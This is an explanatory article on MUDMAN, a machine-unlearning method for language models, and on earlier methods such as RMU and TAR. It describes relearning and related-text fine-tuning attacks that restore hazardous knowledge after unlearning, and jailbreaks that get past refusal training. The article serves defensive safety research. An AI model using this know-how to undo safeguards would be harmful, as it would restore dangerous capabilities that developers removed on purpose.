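# MUDMAN: a method for making language models forget in a way that survives retraining

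## What unlearning tries to do, and how retraining undoes it

MUDMAN (Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking And Normalization) is a method for removing a chosen skill or body of knowledge from a language model in a way that further training does not quickly reverse. It belongs to the field of machine unlearning, which developed in response to privacy law and requests to delete personal data. Safety researchers later adopted unlearning to strip models of knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

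A language model consists of a fixed sequence of calculations and a very large set of numbers, called weights, used in them. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To train the model, the developer runs it on a passage and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over those tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one. The gradient is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a small step against its gradient lowers the loss, and training repeats that step over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller and more specific set of texts after the main training run, called pretraining.

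Unlearning is also a form of further training, with the aim partly reversed. It needs a forget set of texts that represent what the model should lose, and a retain set of texts on which it should perform as well as before. For hazardous biology, the forget set might be research papers on pathogens and the retain set ordinary encyclopedia articles. Unlearning tends to damage abilities outside the target, which is called disruption. Making a model forget is trivial if it doesn't have to remain useful. As Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a developer could defeat every attacker by overwriting the weights with noise, but this would make the model unusable for everyone.

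### Why refusal is not enough

Most developers deal with dangerous requests by training the model to refuse them. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a user can still get at it by finding the right wording (a jailbreak) or by training the model a little further. This is a serious problem for developers who publish the weights, because anyone can download the model and fine-tune it, and the developer can't recall it afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues note that existing safeguards fail after a handful of fine-tuning steps.

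Companies that keep their weights private face a milder version of the problem when they sell fine-tuning as a service, since customers choose the training texts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning suits this case because the provider can run it after the customer fine-tunes and before serving the model, so even a successful jailbreak can't extract the removed knowledge. When the weights are published, an attacker can train the model after unlearning. Unlearning then has to survive whatever training follows, which is much harder.

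Leaving the dangerous texts out of pretraining would avoid the problem, but a developer with a finished model would have to start again from scratch, and Li and colleagues add that fine-tuning can put the missing knowledge back in. Unlearning has the same limit, because an attacker with enough text and computing power can teach a model anything. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly set aside attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original training cost. The realistic goal is to make relearning attacks, which use fine-tuning to restore the removed ability, expensive enough to deter attackers.

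### The main methods before MUDMAN

Gradient difference is the simplest approach. It trains the model on one combined loss:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

Minimizing this total raises the loss on the forget set and lowers the loss on the retain set, and α sets how much the retain set counts. When α is zero, only the forget term remains and the method becomes gradient ascent. The forget loss has no upper limit, so the total can always fall further as the model gets worse at the forget texts, and training can diverge.

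Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead works on the model's activations. A model processes text in layers, and its activations are the numbers that each layer produces for every token and passes to the next layer. Li and colleagues introduced RMU along with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The 1,273 biology questions form WMDP-Bio. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the question writers asked about precursors to the hazardous material and topics close to it. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not prove that it could help one.

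RMU's loss has two terms. Before training, the developer picks a layer ℓ and draws a random vector *u* of length one, which then stays fixed. On a forget text the loss is

$$\lVert a'_\ell(x_{\text{forget}}) - c \cdot u \rVert^2$$

where *a′* stands for the activations of the model in training and *c* is a large constant. On a retain text it is

$$\lVert a'_\ell(x_{\text{retain}}) - a_\ell(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

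where *a* stands for the activations of the original model. The total adds the two, with a weight α on the retain term. Hazardous text therefore drives layer ℓ towards one big meaningless vector, and the later layers compute on junk, whereas ordinary text passes through almost as before. The informal research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which sets out both terms in this form, gives a sample of the result: in reply to a virology question, an RMU model produced the word "The" a couple of times and then a run of blank lines.

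TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues built for models with published weights, assumes that the attacker acts after the defender. It has two stages. The first scrambles representations much as RMU does, except that each token gets its own fixed random vector and training pulls the activations in every layer towards it. Training also includes an ordinary language-modelling loss on the retain set to limit the damage.

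The second stage trains against simulated attackers. In each round the algorithm copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At points along that path it measures a tamper-resistance loss on the copy, and it uses the resulting gradients to update the original model. In symbols, with θ for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, TAR looks for

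$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The two λs scale the terms, and the retain loss combines language modelling with a penalty on activations that drift. An exact gradient would have to trace the effect of each model weight through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights. This shortcut comes from meta-learning, which trains a model while taking into account how later training will change it.

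The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a good deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's cross-entropy, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then stayed low, so the attacker only had to train past those steps. Maximising entropy, which means making the attacked copy spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, kept the attacker's loss high throughout the attack.

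They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives their biosecurity results as the percentage of questions answered correctly, where random guessing would score 25. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, excluding subjects close to the target.

| Model | General knowledge before attack | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack (average) |
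|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR, scrambling stage only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR, simulated attackers only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR, both stages | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Nearly all of TAR's resistance comes from the simulated attackers. Scrambling mainly lowers the score before any attack. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by a large margin, 10.6 points on average across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It held up unevenly against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In attacks of 1,000 steps, the outcome varied with the order of the attacker's data.

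### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

RMU's score may have jumped from 31.2 to 64.9 because the attack taught the model the biology again, or because the model had never lost the biology and the attack only made it accessible. We can't tell which from the number of steps the recovery took, because nobody knows how many steps a model would need to relearn biology it had actually lost.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. Knowledge is hidden if it remains in the weights but no longer shows in the answers. For removal they give a strict definition. Take a question that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the correct answer and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The knowledge is gone if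 and only if the mutual information between them is zero:

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Someone who could read the unlearned weights perfectly would then still do no better than a coin toss.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with disjoint-facts relearning, an attack that some later work calls a low mutual information attack. They collect facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and unlearn all of them. Then they fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the facts and test it on the others. The fine-tuning cannot have taught the model the test answers, so if its accuracy on the test facts returns, those facts must have stayed in the weights.

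Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions, four for fine-tuning and one for testing. One dataset held event years, another drew on unrelated MMLU categories, and another was a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. The last consisted of random birthdays for made-up people, which the model had to learn by fine-tuning before unlearning them. Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. They measured the recovery rate, which is the accuracy on the held-out facts after unlearning and retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, it was above 88% with every method. Retraining brought back the event years even when they ran RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to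 25%.

The birthdays were an exception, with the recovery rate staying below 35% for gradient difference and for wrong answers. That is not far from what guessing among four options would give, though RMU failed here as well. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easy to reverse. They warn that tests on freshly taught facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is, though they note that they tried only one such dataset.

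A high recovery rate in their test is strong evidence that knowledge was only hidden, but the test is not designed to prove removal. A low rate could mean only that a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, where retraining on other facts would not reach it. The test also does not extend to skills. Programming ability, for example, cannot be split into parts that are learned independently.

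An attacker may not need any of the forgotten facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on general public text that was related to the forbidden subject but didn't directly answer any test question. This requires only open weights or a fine-tuning service. The models answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the answer options, and a language model graded the replies. The original model, Zephyr-7B, averaged 5.92. Unlearning lowered the average to 1.09 with gradient difference and 1.67 with gradient ascent, and fine-tuning on the related text raised both to 5.2. In another experiment, a model recovered the name "Hermione Granger" after fine-tuning on Harry Potter passages that never mention her. Heavier unlearning made such recovery harder. Related text could in principle teach a model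 something useful about the test questions, so this is slightly weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it, but the attack is closer to what an outsider could carry out.

Making a model imitate ignorance more closely does not stop retraining from undoing the unlearning either. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to copy the outputs of another that had never seen the unwanted material. Those outputs are about the best behaviour an unlearning method could aim for, but a few steps of fine-tuning still reversed the effect. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that vulnerability differs substantially between relearning within the removed field and fine-tuning on other subjects, so a good result against one is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

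### Where MUDMAN comes in

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), Filip Sondej (Jagiellonian University), Yushi Yang (University of Oxford), Mikołaj Kniejski (University of Warsaw) and Marcel Windys (independent researcher) set out to find which parts of an unlearning algorithm make its effects last. They had run hundreds of small experiments over eight months. Their post *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report* says that almost every technique raised the loss on the forget set, but fine-tuning typically restored the lost accuracy almost at once.

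MUDMAN keeps TAR's simulated attacker and adds a rule for choosing which weights to change, on the view that it is better to avoid damaging a model than to repair it afterwards. The paper was first posted on 14 June 2025 and last revised on 28 November. It appeared at *AI That Keeps Up*, a workshop on updating large models held on 7 December 2025 during NeurIPS, one of the field's main annual conferences. The paper's main baseline is an adapted version of TAR without the scrambling stage, and it does not compare MUDMAN with RMU.

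## How MUDMAN computes an update, and why it might last

MUDMAN repeats a short loop many times. In each pass, it trains the main model a little on the retain set, trains an adversary a little on the forget set, and uses the adversary to work out how the main model should unlearn. The adversary starts as a copy of the main model, and its training imitates an attacker fine-tuning their own copy. Sondej and colleagues confine all these updates to a few of the model's weight matrices.

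### One loop, step by step

The main model has weights θ, the adversary has weights φ, and the retain accumulator *a* is a running average of retain gradients that starts at zero.

1. Every *n* loops, overwrite the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model: $\phi \leftarrow \theta$. In all other loops the adversary carries on from its last state.
2. Take a batch of retain text, compute the main model's language-modelling gradient $g_r$ on it, and fold that into the accumulator: $a \leftarrow \mu a + (1-\mu) g_r$. The constant μ sets how slowly old batches fade.
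3. Train the main model with the accumulator: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_r a$.
4. Take a batch of forget text and train the adversary to predict it: $\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha_{\text{adv}} \nabla L_{\text{LM}}(\phi)$.
5. On the same forget batch, compute the unlearning gradient $g_u$, which is the gradient of an unlearning loss with respect to the adversary's weights.
6. Divide $g_u$ by its length, measured over all the trained matrices together.
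7. Set to zero every entry of the result whose sign differs from the sign of the same entry in *a*. Multiply what remains by a learning rate $\alpha_u$ and subtract it from the main model's weights.

The paper's pseudocode differs slightly at step 5 from its listing in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. The pseudocode takes the unlearning gradient after the adversary's training step, while the listing saves time by reusing the predictions the adversary made before that step. In the first loop after a copy, the adversary has not yet been trained when it makes those predictions, so its training affects the unlearning gradient only in later loops. Running the listing with a fresh copy in every loop would therefore remove most of the simulated attack.

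Each loop of the listing takes five passes through the network. A forward pass computes predictions and a backward pass computes gradients. The retain batch takes one of each. The forget batch takes one forward pass and two backward passes, one to train the adversary and one to unlearn. If the unlearning loss is the training loss with its sign reversed, the two backward passes give the same gradients with opposite signs, so only one is needed.

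Memory use comes to

$$\text{size(model)} + 3 \times \text{size(trained matrices)}$$

because the algorithm has to store the adversary's version of each trained matrix, its gradient and its accumulator. The adversary shares every frozen weight with the main model. Ordinary gradient descent on the whole model stores a gradient for every weight, so MUDMAN needs less memory than that as long as the trained matrices make up less than a third of the model.

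Step 5 accepts any unlearning loss. Negative cross-entropy worked best in the experiments that scored methods by their loss on the forget set. Negative entropy, which TAR also uses to push predictions towards an even spread, gave the best results on WMDP-Bio. Sondej and colleagues also designed a loss that works on logits, the raw scores *z* that the model converts into probabilities. It takes the correct token's logit minus the average logit:

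$$L_{\text{logit}} = z_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} z_v$$

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Their worry was that a model can raise its cross-entropy by boosting some wrong token until it drowns out the right one, which removes nothing. The logit loss targets the right token's own score. It sometimes beat the other losses, but not reliably across datasets.

### Why the gradient comes from an adversary

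The adversary comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, devised for the opposite purpose. They wanted initial weights from which a model could learn a new task in a few steps. For each of several tasks *i*, MAML takes a training step from the shared weights and then updates those weights according to how well the adapted copies perform:

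$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

The gradient in the second formula has to pass back through the first, and by the chain rule it equals

$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_i') = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i(\theta_i')$$

The second derivatives in the bracket take a lot of computation. First-order MAML avoids them by replacing the whole bracket with the identity matrix *I*, as *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains. The method then computes an ordinary gradient at the adapted weights and applies it to the original ones. Finn and colleagues found that this shortcut reduces performance only slightly. In TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues use it for the opposite goal of finding initial weights that are a poor starting point for every simulated attacker.

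MUDMAN simplifies the procedure further. Standard MAML trains several copies of the model in an inner loop, adds up their gradients and only then updates the main model. Sondej and colleagues found in early experiments that updating the adversary and the main model in turn within a single loop worked better. They also train one adversary for longer instead of several briefly. When they compared these approaches with equal compute, using LoRA adapters (small trainable add-ons) as the adversaries, several adversaries did no better than one. They suspect this is because each adversary has to repeat much the same learning.

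A drawback of the single loop is that the main model changes between copies while the adversary continues from an older version of it, so $g_u$ only approximates the gradient from an attack on the current model. Sondej and colleagues tried moving the adversary's weights slightly towards the main model's in every loop. This helped a lot in one test on Python code but was unreliable on other datasets, and they left it out of the final algorithm.

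Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning can be reversed because it only makes harmful circuits (groups of weights that together carry out some function) dormant, so that they remain in the model but no longer activate. The gradient for a weight is the activation flowing into it multiplied by the gradient flowing back from later layers, so a weight that receives no activation gets no gradient. Further unlearning leaves that weight unchanged, and an attacker can revive it. Under this hypothesis, training the adversary on the forget set could help unlearning last by reactivating the dormant circuits so that unlearning can continue to erase them.

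The MUDMAN paper cites *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) for the claim that training leaves circuits dormant. In that study, Lee, Bai and colleagues trained the small model GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic language, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the weight vectors that promote toxic words hardly changed. The model had learned to avoid activating them, and reactivating them brought the toxic language back. But *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports that reduced activation of toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Both results concern preference training, so they are indirect evidence about unlearning.

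A more relevant experiment is one that Sondej and colleagues list among their failures. They dropped the adversary, computed the forget-set gradient once on the original model, where the unwanted ability was still active, and kept unlearning along that fixed gradient with masking as usual. This worked about as well as full meta-learning at first but later stopped working, apparently because the gradient was out of date. The hypothesis predicts this if the adversary serves to keep revealing where the ability is stored in the weights. The result isn't decisive, because they did not check inside the model whether any circuit had gone dormant or come back.

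A less favorable explanation is that the main model only becomes resistant to the particular attack it trains against. A commenter on *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report* similarly argued that methods of this type tend to be weak against attacks they did not train on. The MUDMAN team replied that meta-learning had seemed fairly general, though they had not checked this rigorously, and that newer versions were getting good results without meta-learning.

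### Disruption Masking

Sondej and colleagues regard step 7 as their main contribution. It addresses a problem that their post illustrates with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can make "Paris" less likely by forgetting the fact, but also by forgetting what "capital" means. When they unlearned the sentence, the model also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. Earlier methods let this damage happen, then train on the retain set to repair it. Sondej and colleagues argue that pretraining has already used a lot of compute to bring the weights close to their best values, so repairs also take a lot of compute and will miss some of the damage.

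Disruption Masking therefore filters the update before it reaches the model. For weight number *i*, the masked update is

$$m_i = g_{u,i} \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,g_{u,i}\, g_{r,i} > 0\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the product of the two entries is positive, meaning they have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The unlearning step therefore changes a weight only when the change also lowers the retain loss. The algorithm uses the accumulator *a* in place of $g_r$, because a single batch is a poor guide to which changes lower the retain loss in general. MUDMAN still trains on the retain set in step 3 to repair the damage that masking doesn't prevent.

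Suppose a model has four trained weights, with these gradients:

$$g_u = (3, -4, 1, -2), \qquad g_r = (1, 2, -1, -1)$$

Subtracting η times a vector *d* from the weights changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\,(g_r \cdot d)$ and lowers the unlearning loss by about $\eta\,(g_u \cdot d)$. With no filter, *d* is $g_u$. Then $g_r \cdot g_u = 3 - 8 - 1 + 2 = -4$, so the retain loss rises by about $4\eta$. Since $g_u \cdot g_u = 9 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 30$, the unlearning loss falls by about $30\eta$.

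The signs agree only for the first and last weights, so masking leaves (3, 0, 0, −2). The retain loss now falls by $3 + 2 = 5$ times η, while the unlearning loss falls by $9 + 4 = 13$ times η. With masking, the step slightly improves the retain loss instead of worsening it, but loses more than half of its unlearning effect.

A gentler filter already existed in continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, compare the gradient *g* for the new task with a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ from stored examples of old tasks. If $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, the step would harm the old tasks, and A-GEM removes the harmful component:

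$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

With $g_u$ as the new gradient and $g_r$ as the reference, the fraction is −4/7 and the result is about (3.57, −2.86, 0.43, −2.57).

| Update | Vector subtracted, before multiplying by η | Change in retain loss | Fall in unlearning loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | (3, −4, 1, −2) | +4η | 30η |
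| A-GEM | (3.57, −2.86, 0.43, −2.57) | 0 | 27.7η |
| Disruption Masking | (3, 0, 0, −2) | −5η | 13η |

Sondej and colleagues report in their post that A-GEM helped, but not enough, and that masking worked better. They report this even though A-GEM looks better on these numbers, with no harm and twice the unlearning.

The arithmetic suggests a reason. A-GEM changes the second weight in a way that raises the retain loss by about 5.7η, and relies on changes to other weights to offset this. They offset it exactly only if the retain gradient is exactly right. Suppose that on other ordinary text the second entry of $g_r$ is 3 instead of 2. The A-GEM step then raises the loss on that text by about 2.9η, while the masked step still lowers it by 5η because it doesn't change that weight. Masking only requires the signs to be right for the weights it changes.

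Sondej and colleagues also tried ranking the weights by how useful and how harmful it would be to change them, with an adjustable cut-off. The best cut-off allowed changes to about half of the weights, roughly the share whose signs agree anyway, so they kept the sign rule, which needs no tuning. They average the retain gradient over batches, but found no benefit in doing the same for the unlearning gradient. Knowing which weights to leave alone seems to matter more than knowing exactly which ones to target.

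### How far the guarantee goes

The paper's abstract states that masking "ensures all updates are non-disruptive". That is true only to first order. Let *m* be the masked vector and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, which describes its curvature. A step of size η then changes the retain loss by approximately

$$-\eta \sum_i g_{r,i}\, m_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, m^\top H m$$

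If the mask uses the exact retain gradient at the current weights, no product in the sum is negative, so the first term can only lower the loss. The curvature term can raise it, and outweighs the first term if the step is large enough. Normalization increases this risk because it stops the steps from shrinking as training goes on.

Masking gives less protection the closer the model's weights are to their best values for the retain texts. If pretraining had brought them exactly to those values, the average retain gradient would be zero. Its sign on any batch would then be noise, and almost any change to the weights would do harm through the curvature term. A real model is not at that point, particularly for whichever retain set the developer chooses, so the signs do contain information.

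The guarantee also covers only what the accumulator represents. In the worked example, if the retain set does not cover some useful ability, and the first entry of that ability's gradient is −1 instead of 1, the masked step would raise the loss on that ability by η. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), which describes the method that A-GEM builds on, states the same two conditions for its own gradient test: the loss must be close to linear over the step, and the stored examples must represent the earlier tasks. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) later acknowledged that some disruption escapes such masks because the retain gradient never matches the real damage perfectly.

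Averaging can hide conflicts even within the retain set. If increasing a weight helps on some texts and hurts on others, the contributions cancel and the weight looks safe to change. Sondej and colleagues tried adding up absolute values instead, so that harm in one context would count even if another context benefited. This treated helpful effects as harmful too, and it did worse than masking. A compromise that only scaled down the helpful effects also did worse than masking.

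The retain and unlearning gradients also come from different weights, the main model's and the adversary's respectively. This does not in itself endanger the retain loss, since any vector with matching signs will lower it to first order, but it makes the amount of unlearning uncertain. The 13η in the example refers to the adversary's unlearning loss, and the main model's could change by a different amount. For the retain loss, the relevant mismatch is timing, because the accumulator averages gradients from earlier versions of the main model and step 3 moves the model again before the mask applies.

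The paper illustrates masking with a plot in which the retain loss rises sharply under ordinary unlearning but stays low under masked unlearning. The commenter on the post found the ordinary run suspiciously bad and suggested that better settings would have kept its retain loss nearly flat. The reply conceded that a lower unlearning rate would have let the repairs keep up better, though not perfectly, but said training would have taken much longer. It proposed describing masking's advantage as less computation for the same unlearning and the same disruption, which is a more modest and more defensible claim than that the updates are harmless. Sondej and colleagues did not rely on the guarantee in their experiments either, and limited how far any method, including MUDMAN, could degrade the model.

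### Normalization and the choice of weights

Late in unlearning, Sondej and colleagues saw the unlearning gradients shrink and progress slow down. With negative entropy as the loss some shrinkage is unavoidable, since its gradient vanishes as the predictions become uniform. Dividing by the gradient's length keeps the strength of unlearning steady and makes the learning rate easier to tune. The length covers all the trained matrices *m* together:

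$$\lVert g_u \rVert = \Big(\sum_{m} \lVert g_{u,m} \rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Normalizing each matrix separately would inflate the update wherever the gradient is small, and a gradient may be small because its matrix has little to do with the unwanted ability. Scaling the whole update to a single length preserves the proportions between matrices.

In the worked example, the length is √30, about 5.48, and the masked update becomes (0.55, 0, 0, −0.37). This update has a length of only 0.66 because MUDMAN measures the length before masking, which makes the step short when few signs agree. Measuring the length after masking would instead scale the remaining entries up to a combined length of 1. On the smallest model, every form of normalization clearly beat using none, but the differences among the forms were less certain, and Sondej and colleagues chose the one that was simplest to program.

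They were also selective about which matrices to train. Each layer of a language model contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately through a large set of neurons. A traditional MLP turns an input *x* into

$$W_{\text{down}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{up}}\, x)$$

where σ is an activation function that outputs roughly zero for strongly negative inputs. Many newer models use a gated version,

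$$W_{\text{down}} \big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x\big)$$

in which ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The best matrix to train was $W_{\text{up}}$ in the traditional design and $W_{\text{gate}}$ in the gated one. In both cases it is the matrix that feeds σ. Training $W_{\text{down}}$, or the attention matrices that determine which tokens influence each other, damaged general performance too much to be worthwhile.

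Sondej and colleagues think this works because only the matrix feeding σ can switch a neuron off. Once a neuron is off, backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients) can't change its incoming or outgoing weights, so an attacker can't retrain it. This argument is exact only if σ is completely flat at zero. With the smooth functions common in language models, the gradients become very small but not zero.

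This explanation is in tension with the one for the adversary, which treats inactive circuits as a weakness because fine-tuning revives them, whereas this one treats inactive neurons as a protection because fine-tuning cannot reach them. Both can hold if a neuron that its own gradients cannot reactivate can still become active again when fine-tuning alters earlier layers and so changes its input. But then switching neurons off only delays an attacker. Sondej and colleagues do not resolve this, and they list the choice of which modules to train as a question for further work.

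## The authors' own experiments

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN by removing one component at a time and measuring how much of the unwanted ability came back after retraining. They used three open models, pythia-14m, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, with roughly 14 million, 135 million and one billion weights. They used the smallest to try ideas quickly and the other two to check the findings on larger, more modern models. All three are much smaller than the eight-billion-weight model in TAR's original tests.

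### Set-up

In half of their main experiments, Sondej and colleagues tried to make models forget how to write Python. The forget set was functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of public code, and the retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They stripped the comments out of the code so that the models would not unlearn English along with it. Programming isn't harmful, but loss on Python code gives a clear signal when comparing methods. The other half used a more realistic target, the molecular biology texts in a large public training collection called the Pile. These texts, called Pile-Bio, were the forget set, and the rest of the Pile was the retain set.

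Each trial had an unlearning stage and then a relearning attack on the same kind of text, both with a fixed amount of compute. The score was the loss on the forget set after the attack, so higher is better. A program called Optuna ran hundreds of trials for each method, using earlier scores to choose the next hyperparameters (settings such as learning rates). A final experiment instead measured Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. The two smaller models do no better than guessing on those questions even before unlearning, while Llama gets about 45% right.

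| Search | Trials | Unlearning passes | Relearning passes | Hours on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-14m | 800 | 300 | 300 | 4 |
| SmolLM-135M | 500 | 300 | 300 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 500 | 120 | 120 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, scored on WMDP-Bio | 300 | 480 | 240 | 20 |

The counts include both forward and backward passes. Each MUDMAN loop takes five passes, so 120 passes allow only 24 loops, or 30 when MUDMAN can reuse a backward pass. A relearning update takes two passes, so the attacker gets 60 updates on Llama in the main experiments and 120 in the WMDP-Bio experiment. The attack always uses plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a learning rate of 0.001, or 0.0003 for WMDP-Bio.

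Sondej and colleagues ended and discarded any trial in which the retain loss rose more than 0.05 above its starting value, so that a method could not win by damaging the model. That rise means the model gives the correct next token about 5% less probability than before. For the WMDP-Bio experiment, the main text gives a different limit, a drop of at most one percentage point on MMLU. The appendix gives a third, under which unlearning pauses when the retain loss is 0.05 above its start, resumes once training on the retain set has brought it back down, and the trial ends if the rise reaches 0.1. The paper does not explain how these rules fit together.

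The MMLU score leaves out all questions about biology and health. That is understandable, since unlearning biology ought to affect them, but Pile-Bio is mostly ordinary molecular biology. This scoring would barely penalize a method that erased the whole subject, including the harmless parts. The experiments are therefore a better test of whether a model keeps its unrelated abilities than of whether it keeps the useful knowledge closest to the target.

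### What each component contributed

Disruption Masking made by far the largest difference. Removing it sharply lowered the forget loss after relearning, and it accounted for most of MUDMAN's lead over the adapted TAR. Every method had the same limit on damage, so masking probably helped by letting the search use stronger unlearning before a trial hit that limit. *Unlearning needs to be more selective progress report* gives the same explanation for why selective techniques beat every other family the team tried.

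The evidence for meta-learning and normalization is less consistent than the evidence for masking. In the experiments scored by forget loss, both tended to help, but not in every combination of model and dataset. Some versions without one of them scored slightly higher than full MUDMAN, though never significantly. On WMDP-Bio, removing either one clearly hurt performance. The paper's conclusion that each component "significantly improves unlearning robustness" across multiple datasets and models is therefore better supported for masking than for the other two.

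Normalization helped most clearly in a separate test on pythia-14m and Python, with 600 unlearning passes and 300 relearning passes. The scores are means, with standard errors, over the last 50 completed trials of a 600-trial search.

| Normalization | Forget loss after relearning |
|---|---|
| None | 4.80 ± 0.14 |
| Each matrix separately | 7.61 ± 0.48 |
| All matrices together, after masking | 7.60 ± 0.49 |
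| All matrices together, before masking (MUDMAN) | 8.51 ± 0.55 |

A loss of 4.80 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 120 for the correct token, and 8.51 to about 1 in 5,000, so normalization made a large difference here. The gap between MUDMAN's version and the next best is 0.90, only a little more than its uncertainty of about 0.73.

The trials behind these error figures each use different hyperparameters, which Optuna picks based on the earlier trials, so they are not repeats of one experiment. In the main experiments, too, each bar in the paper's charts averages the last 30 valid trials of a single search, or the last 60 for WMDP-Bio. The standard error therefore describes the scatter late in one search and doesn't measure how much the result would differ in a second search. That scatter was wide, since a standard error of 0.55 over 50 trials implies a standard deviation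 of about 3.9.

Averaging late trials also favors methods that are easy to tune. A method that works very well in a narrow range of settings can score below one that works fairly well in a broad range. Normalization makes tuning easier, so some of its advantage in the table may come from that and not from a better top result. A developer would welcome easier tuning, but would publish only the best model from the search.

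The charts scored by forget loss come from a version of MUDMAN that still pulled the adversary's weights towards the main model's, with a strength tuned by Optuna. According to one part of the paper's appendix, this step does not help, which seems to conflict with its large benefit in the separate Python test. If that benefit carries over, the final algorithm, which lacks the step, would do worse on Python than the published charts suggest. The exact scores are for a slightly different algorithm, but the comparison between masking and no masking probably still holds because the effect was so large.

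### The small drop on WMDP-Bio

Accuracy on WMDP-Bio is the result that bears most directly on dangerous knowledge. Without unlearning, Llama-3.2-1B scored 43.5% after the same fine-tuning on Pile-Bio. Guessing gives 25%, so no method could show a true drop of more than about 18.5 points. Sondej and colleagues had to make each trial three times as long as before to get a significant decrease. To save time, they tuned only the unlearning and retaining rates and took the remaining settings from earlier searches. MUDMAN outperformed the adapted TAR and every version of MUDMAN with a component removed, but its drop in accuracy was modest.

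Fabien Roger, a co-author of the disjoint-facts test, commented on the progress report that the result was surprisingly weak for a model whose loss on Pile-Bio had risen by 0.3, which means the correct token's typical probability had fallen by about a quarter. Sondej agreed that the drop was "underwhelming" and said this was because the method was still not selective enough and Pile-Bio overlaps little with the WMDP questions.

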